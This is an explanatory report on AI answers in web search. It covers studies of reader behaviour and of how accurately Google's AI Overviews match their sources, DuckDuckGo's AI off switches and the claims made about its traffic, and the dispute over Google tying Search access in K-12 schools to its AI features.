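In an experiment, *The Washington Post* randomly gave some readers who used its own search page an AI answer above the usual list of articles. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 37,561 readers who used the page in October and early November 2024. Those given AI answers made 29% more searches than the others. They read 18% less of the newspaper's articles per search but, because they searched more, 6% more in total.

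Readers with AI answers were also more likely to search again without opening an article. Some were probably following up on an answer they liked, and others may not have got what they needed. The experiment measured readers' use but not their satisfaction. It is also a poor guide to the number of searches on Google, because these readers were searching a single newspaper's archive.

Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, had 30 social scientists and students use an academic search engine both with and without AI summaries of the top five results, and asked which version they preferred. Fifteen preferred the version with summaries, eight preferred the version without, and seven had no preference. Average satisfaction was 5.37 out of 7 with summaries and 4.90 without, a difference that could be due to chance in a group of this size.

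Chance could also explain the lead for summaries. If people with a preference were evenly divided, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 8 would occur about one time in five. Still, these participants had just tried both versions, which neither DuckDuckGo's voters nor most survey respondents had been asked to do. Those who liked the summaries mostly mentioned speed and a useful starting point, while those who didn't like them mostly doubted their reliability. One participant asked for the feature to be optional.

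### How accurate AI Overviews are

Satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy, because people who read only the AI answer usually cannot tell when it is wrong. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* includes a large recent test of whether the pages Google cites support the claims in its AI Overviews.

The researchers collected 7,583 AI Overviews and downloaded the pages they cited. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, divided each AI Overview into factual claims, about 13 on average, and compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages. Two people checked a sample of 100 of the model's verdicts and, after settling the few disagreements between them, agreed with 98.

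Of the 98,020 claims, 89% had support in the cited pages and 11% did not:

- **Missing from the sources:** No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims.
- **Contradicted:** A cited page said the opposite of 2.7% of the claims.
- **Disputed:** The cited pages disagreed with each other about 1.4% of the claims.

There was about one contradicted claim for every three AI Overviews. For example, one overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, although a page it cited explained that the spacecraft would only loop around it. The errors were unevenly spread, with about 42% of AI Overviews having support for every claim and fewer than 3% having support for less than half.

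The true rate of unsupported claims is probably below 11%, partly because the researchers did not download pages from social media and video sites, which AI Overviews often cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the AI Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Live information also made some claims wrongly appear unsupported. Only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, mainly because weather forecasts had changed before the researchers downloaded the pages. Health had the highest rate of support, at about 95%.

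The test measured whether AI Overviews matched their sources, not whether they were true. A claim can be correct even if no cited page mentions it, and an AI Overview can repeat a source's mistake. About half of the study's trending queries were about sport, so the rate may differ for typical searches.

Ordinary links also lead to mistakes, so the quality of the sources matters. On a published credibility scale from 0 to 1, the pages that AI Overviews cited averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results. But the first three links scored slightly higher than the AI Overviews' sources, 0.75 to 0.74. These links gained the most clicks when Agarwal and Sen hid AI Overviews, so people who stop at the AI answer are mostly skipping pages at least as credible as the ones it cites.

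## Off switches and the use of AI-free search since the vote

People who dislike AI answers may leave them on because they don't know about the setting or don't want to bother changing it. The number of people who use an AI feature therefore depends partly on whether the search company turns it on by default.

A default is the setting that applies until someone changes it. Opt-in features are off by default, while opt-out features are on until the user turns them off. An off switch removes a feature permanently, whereas Google's Web filter avoids AI Overviews for only one search at a time. Kagi's question-mark rule, which one of DuckDuckGo's voters praised, lets people opt in search by search.

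Suppose 100 people use a search engine that has just added AI answers. Twenty-five like them enough to turn them on, 25 dislike them enough to turn them off, and the other 50 never open the settings. If AI answers are off by default, 25 people will see them, and if they are on by default, 75 will. The company could truthfully say that three-quarters of its users left AI off in the first case or kept it on in the second, even though users' opinions are the same in both. Without an off switch, all 100 would see AI answers.

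Search Assist is opt-out and appears sometimes by default, so people who see it have not necessarily chosen it.

### What users can turn off

DuckDuckGo's *Optional AI* sets out the company's policy that users can turn off or reduce every AI feature. On the search site, they open the AI settings, choose "Never" for Search Assist, turn off Duck.ai and save. DuckDuckGo's browser has a separate switch for Duck.ai.

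These choices do not carry over between devices. In Lireo's *Quick Tip*, a blogger explained that people have to turn off DuckDuckGo's AI answers in each browser they use and in its app. The blogger had turned them off in several browsers and on a relative's Android phone after getting bad results from AI search. DuckDuckGo does not ask users to log in, so it presumably stores the choice in the browser, and clearing the browser's data would erase it. The No-AI page avoids this problem because its settings are tied to its web address.

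In the third quarter of 2026, DuckDuckGo (2026) added a "Use DuckDuckGo Without AI" button to its browser on phones and computers. The button turns off Duck.ai, hides AI answers and filters known AI spam sites out of image results. Users previously had to change these settings separately.

Google still has no equivalent. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that assesses technology for children, tested Google's AI search features. Its *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* says that no parent, school administrator or student can turn them off. The Next Web noted that parents can block Google's website on a child's account, but this also removes the ordinary links.

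| Feature | Default | Off switch | Other ways to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuckDuckGo's Search Assist | Shown sometimes | Yes | No-AI page |
| DuckDuckGo's links to Duck.ai | Shown | Yes | No-AI page |
| AI images in DuckDuckGo's results | Shown | A filter that misses some | No-AI page |
| Google's AI Overviews | Shown when Google expects them to help | No | Web filter, one search at a time |
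| Google's AI Mode | Users normally choose to open it | No | Not opening it |

DuckDuckGo does not appear to have published the share of its users who turn AI off. It could probably work this out without identifying anyone, by counting the searches that arrive with Search Assist set to "never". The result would be better evidence about DuckDuckGo's own users than the vote, because it would be based on what they did on its site. But it would probably understate how many dislike AI answers. In the example of 100 people, 25 would have used the off switch, and nobody would know what the 50 who never opened the settings thought.

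### DuckDuckGo's AI features after the vote

DuckDuckGo promoted its Yes-AI and No-AI pages after the vote and kept adding AI features. In the third quarter of 2026 it began showing Search Assist more often for searches in French, Italian, German, Dutch and Spanish. It also let people choose an AI model and create images from its homepage, ask a second model the same question, and send highlighted text from any web page to Duck.ai.

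Critics can reasonably ask why DuckDuckGo showed AI answers to more people after its public vote went nine to one against AI. One online commenter on the result pointed out that the company was going to continue with AI anyway.

The company replies that the vote was about choice. In the launch post, Weinberg had promised people on both sides "or somewhere in between" the option of using AI or not, so DuckDuckGo never promised to do what the majority wanted. The company also has a good reason not to treat the vote as an instruction from its users, because anyone on the web could take part and a separate DuckDuckGo poll of its own users split almost evenly. Removing Search Assist for everyone could have taken a useful feature away from about half of them.

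This reply justifies offering AI well, but the default less well. Someone who searches in French and has never opened the settings now sees more AI answers without asking for them. Making the existing "on demand" setting the default would better fit the slogan "AI should be a choice", and anyone who wanted more AI answers could still change it.

DuckDuckGo would probably object that many people would then miss something useful. Its staff said on the company's podcast that Search Assist should, on average, put better information higher on the page, and that users had reacted very positively. The company has said its internal research supports this, but without published figures, outsiders cannot tell how large the improvement is or whether people who rarely use AI also benefit.

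The company does make some AI features opt-in, such as new keyboard shortcuts that open Duck.ai from anywhere on a computer. But an unused shortcut would hardly bother anyone, while a Search Assist answer takes up space on the results page. The company's own argument about choice is therefore a stronger reason to make Search Assist opt-in than the shortcuts.

### Visits and installs after Google's May announcement

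On 19 May 2026, at its I/O developer conference, Google announced a search box redesigned around AI. According to MacRumors' *DuckDuckGo's 'No AI' Search Traffic Climbs as Users Reject Google's AI Overhaul* (2026), the new box offered AI suggestions as people typed and let them ask follow-up questions. Google also expanded the use of personal information from Gmail and Google Photos, and introduced agents, which are programs that search on a user's behalf.

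DuckDuckGo soon reported a rise in its traffic. Weinberg accused Google of "force-feeding AI" without a way to opt out, according to Tom's Guide's *Google is force-feeding AI with no way to opt*. All the figures in the table come from DuckDuckGo, which gave them to news sites.

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to the No-AI page | Average, 20–25 May | Up 22.7% on the previous week |
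| | Highest day to 25 May (24 May) | Up 27.7% |
| | 28 May | About three times the normal level |
| | Average reported on 29 May | About 84% above normal |
| App installs in the United States | Average, 20–25 May | Up 18.1% on the previous week |
| | Highest day (25 May) | Up 30.5% |
| Installs on iPhones and iPads | Average, 20–25 May | Up 33% |
| | Highest day (25 May) | Up 69.9% |

Some reports presented a single day's peak as the figure for a longer period. The headline of PC Gamer's *DuckDuckGo's AI-free search saw nearly 28 percent more visits* applied the 27.7% rise to the whole week after Google's announcement, although the article gave the lower average. Manila Bulletin's *DuckDuckGo's 'No AI' search is surging* (2026) reported that iPhone and iPad installs had risen nearly 70% in a week, about twice the average rise.

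Google's announcement probably caused at least part of the early increase. DuckDuckGo stated in Thurrott's *DuckDuckGo Usage Surges Since Google I/O 26* (2026) that "U.S. growth ran multiples of the international rate", as one would expect after an announcement aimed mainly at Americans. However, the highest day for installs, 25 May, was Memorial Day, a U.S. public holiday, and DuckDuckGo was comparing it with an ordinary Monday. People may install more apps on a day off, which would produce the same difference between the United States and other countries.

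The holiday does not explain the much larger increase on Thursday 28 May. Up to 25 May, visits to the No-AI page had averaged only 22.7% above the previous week, so most of the rise that produced the 84% average must have come in the next few days. By then more than a week had passed since Google's announcement. News stories about DuckDuckGo's growth may have sent curious readers to the page.

New browser extensions may also have contributed. PC Gamer's *Traffic to DuckDuckGo's proudly 'No AI' search page has tripled* (2026) reported that by 30 May DuckDuckGo was promoting extensions for Chrome and Firefox that make the No-AI page a person's default search engine. Someone who had visited the page once a day might visit it with every search after installing the extension. Existing DuckDuckGo users could also switch to it from the ordinary site. Visits to the No-AI page can therefore triple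 while the number of people using it rises much less and the total number of DuckDuckGo users hardly changes.

People were evidently looking for ways to avoid AI search. According to eWeek's *Google AI Recommends DuckDuckGo to Users Avoiding AI Search* (2026), DuckDuckGo said that Google's own AI answers had recommended it to these users. The anecdote is good publicity for DuckDuckGo, but it doesn't show how many people asked.

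### Why the percentages need a base

The published percentages cannot show how many people changed their behavior, because they were given without the number of visits or installs before the rise. Tripling would add 40,000 daily visits to the No-AI page if it normally received 20,000, and four million if it normally received two million. DuckDuckGo claims more than 100 million users, so the first increase would be trivial for the company and the second substantial.

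Percentages for app installs are even easier to misread, because they measure how fast new people arrive, not how many use the app. Suppose the app has five million American users and 50,000 people install it in a normal week. An 18.1% rise in installs would add about 9,000 people that week, less than 0.2% of its users. Some of them would soon delete the app or keep using Google as well.

Gizmodo's *DuckDuckGo’s Doing Numbers* said that people were leaving Google "in droves", but StatCounter's market-share figures do not support this. In September 2026 Google still had about 90% of the worldwide search market, and DuckDuckGo had less than 1%. At those shares, DuckDuckGo could grow by 30% by taking only about one in every 400 of Google's searches. According to Google, its searches were still growing in October.

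The rise in DuckDuckGo's overall use does not seem to have lasted at its early level. Manila Bulletin reported on 2 June that the company's total web visits were up by around 30%. Its worldwide share was 0.76% in March, so a lasting increase of that size would have raised it to about 1% if searching in general grew at its usual pace. By September its share was slightly lower than in March.

StatCounter measures share by counting visits to other websites, and hiding AI answers makes people click more links, at least on Google. A large, lasting move to the No-AI page should therefore have raised DuckDuckGo's measured share by more than its share of searches, which makes a lasting surge in overall use even less likely. But a smaller increase in the United States, where the growth was concentrated, might not show up in worldwide figures. DuckDuckGo's average US share over the first nine months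 of the year can't show whether there was one, because it combines the months before and after Google's announcement.

The market-share figures cannot show whether the No-AI page kept its extra visitors. The page's traffic could have stayed high without noticeably changing the company's market share if most of those visitors already used DuckDuckGo, or if the page accounts for only a small part of its searches.

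In November, NewsRadio 630 WLAP's *DuckDuckGo Targets Schools Amid Google's AI Policy Shift* (2026) mentioned a 30% increase in app installs without giving a date. The figure is probably the one-day peak from May, so it is not evidence of growth in the autumn.

### Google Search in American schools

A similar argument about defaults reached American schools in autumn 2026. Google had opened its Gemini chatbot to students of all ages, and administrators who did not want it had to turn it off. Educators disagreed about this in Education Week's *Google has made Gemini broadly available in K-12* (2026). One feared that teachers would lose their creativity and professional judgement. Another pointed out that nearly all his students could already use the chatbot on their phones.

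Turning off the chatbot did not remove AI answers from Google Search. Common Sense Media gave AI Overviews and AI Mode its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk". In its tests, the features completed all 180 homework assignments and failed in all five categories of severe harm, including by missing signs of suicide risk. The Next Web reported that the organisation advised students to stop using Google Search until schools could disable the AI features.

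Los Angeles Unified School District, the second largest in the country, restricted students' use of AI in September. It has since reportedly used another company's app to block AI Overviews (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?*).

On 3 November Google announced that it would turn off Gemini, two related products and Google Search by default for the accounts of K-12 students (kindergarten to the end of high school) until administrators turned them on. In a statement quoted by Schwartz (2026) in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*, Google said it was responding to schools, teachers, researchers and policymakers.

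For the chatbot, this is a move from opt-out to opt-in, so cautious schools get what they need without doing anything. The dispute is about Search, where Google plans no setting that removes the AI but keeps the links. A school that wants students to have neither AI Overviews nor AI Mode therefore has to give up Google's search engine as well. Radar Digital's *Google will block Search in schools that refuse AI* (2026) reported that the change would start in 2027 and that schools could choose between two versions of Search, neither completely free of AI.

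Accounts differ on which AI tools a school would have to accept to keep Google Search. CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* (2026) reported that schools would lose Search if they declined Google's other AI tools for students. Merod described a narrower condition, under which schools would have to accept only the AI features within Search. The difference matters to a school that would tolerate AI Overviews but does not want students to have a chatbot. The part of Google's statement that Schwartz quoted does not settle the question. Google promised to give schools more details in the coming months.

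Google's vice president for education, Chris Phillips, justified the condition by saying that "Search and AI are deeply integrated", NewsRadio 630 WLAP reported. That is a weak reason for refusing to hide AI answers, although it is true of ranking, where search engines have used machine learning for years. Google already offers a page of plain links through its Web filter, Los Angeles reportedly blocks AI Overviews with an outside app, and researchers have removed them with a browser extension. Google could presumably do the same for student accounts, though it might take some engineering and support work.

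Critics thought Google had other motives. CBS News reported that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was among those who accused the company of trying to pressure schools into using AI. In *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* (Rogelberg, 2026), a critic of educational technology said Google's business interest in the plan was clear but the plan's value for learning was not. Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, called the plan a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage" at a meeting on 13 November.

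Gonez also argued that the timing was no coincidence, because the announcement followed restrictions on AI in the country's two largest school districts. The order of events fits that suspicion but does not prove it. Google was already under pressure to stop turning on Gemini by default and may have applied one rule to all its student products for simplicity.

The plan will also make Google's figures on school use harder to interpret. If a school turns on AI because its students need a search engine, Google could count it among the schools that chose AI. Suppose 60 of 100 schools want only links and 40 want AI. If half of the 60 turn Search on anyway, Google would have 70 schools using AI search, although only 40 wanted it.

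Google has also announced Guided Learning, a feature that takes students through a problem in steps when Search detects a request for certain kinds of homework help. A student who pastes in a physics problem, for example, would get prompts for working through the concepts instead of an immediate solution. A pilot in selected American schools was due to begin later in November. If the feature works, it would address the finding that Google's AI completed every assignment, but a school that wanted no AI in Search still couldn't turn it off.

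### DuckDuckGo's offer to schools

Weinberg responded to Google's announcement by publishing instructions for making DuckDuckGo a school's default search engine and inviting schools to contact the company for help. Bazbaz called Google's approach monopolistic, NewsRadio 630 WLAP reported. The dispute let DuckDuckGo present itself again as the company that offers a choice, and schools could bring it many young users.

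A school that switched to the ordinary DuckDuckGo site would still get some AI answers, because Search Assist is on by default there. It would need to use the No-AI page and find a way to stop students from returning to the ordinary site or opening Duck.ai. DuckDuckGo's No-AI browser extension offers limited help with this. TechRepublic's *DuckDuckGo Makes AI-Free Search Easier To Set as Default* described it as a consumer product, not a tool for managing an organisation's computers.

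DuckDuckGo offers schools a search engine that shows links without AI answers, something Google does not plan to offer. It is unclear how many schools have switched to DuckDuckGo.

Merod reported that by 1 December opposition was growing among district leaders and policymakers, and that large school systems were taking a firmer position against AI in Google Search. Google does not appear to have withdrawn the plan. It still has time to add a links-only version before the change takes effect in 2027. Until then, schools that want Google's links without its AI answers need outside software, which Los Angeles reportedly uses.
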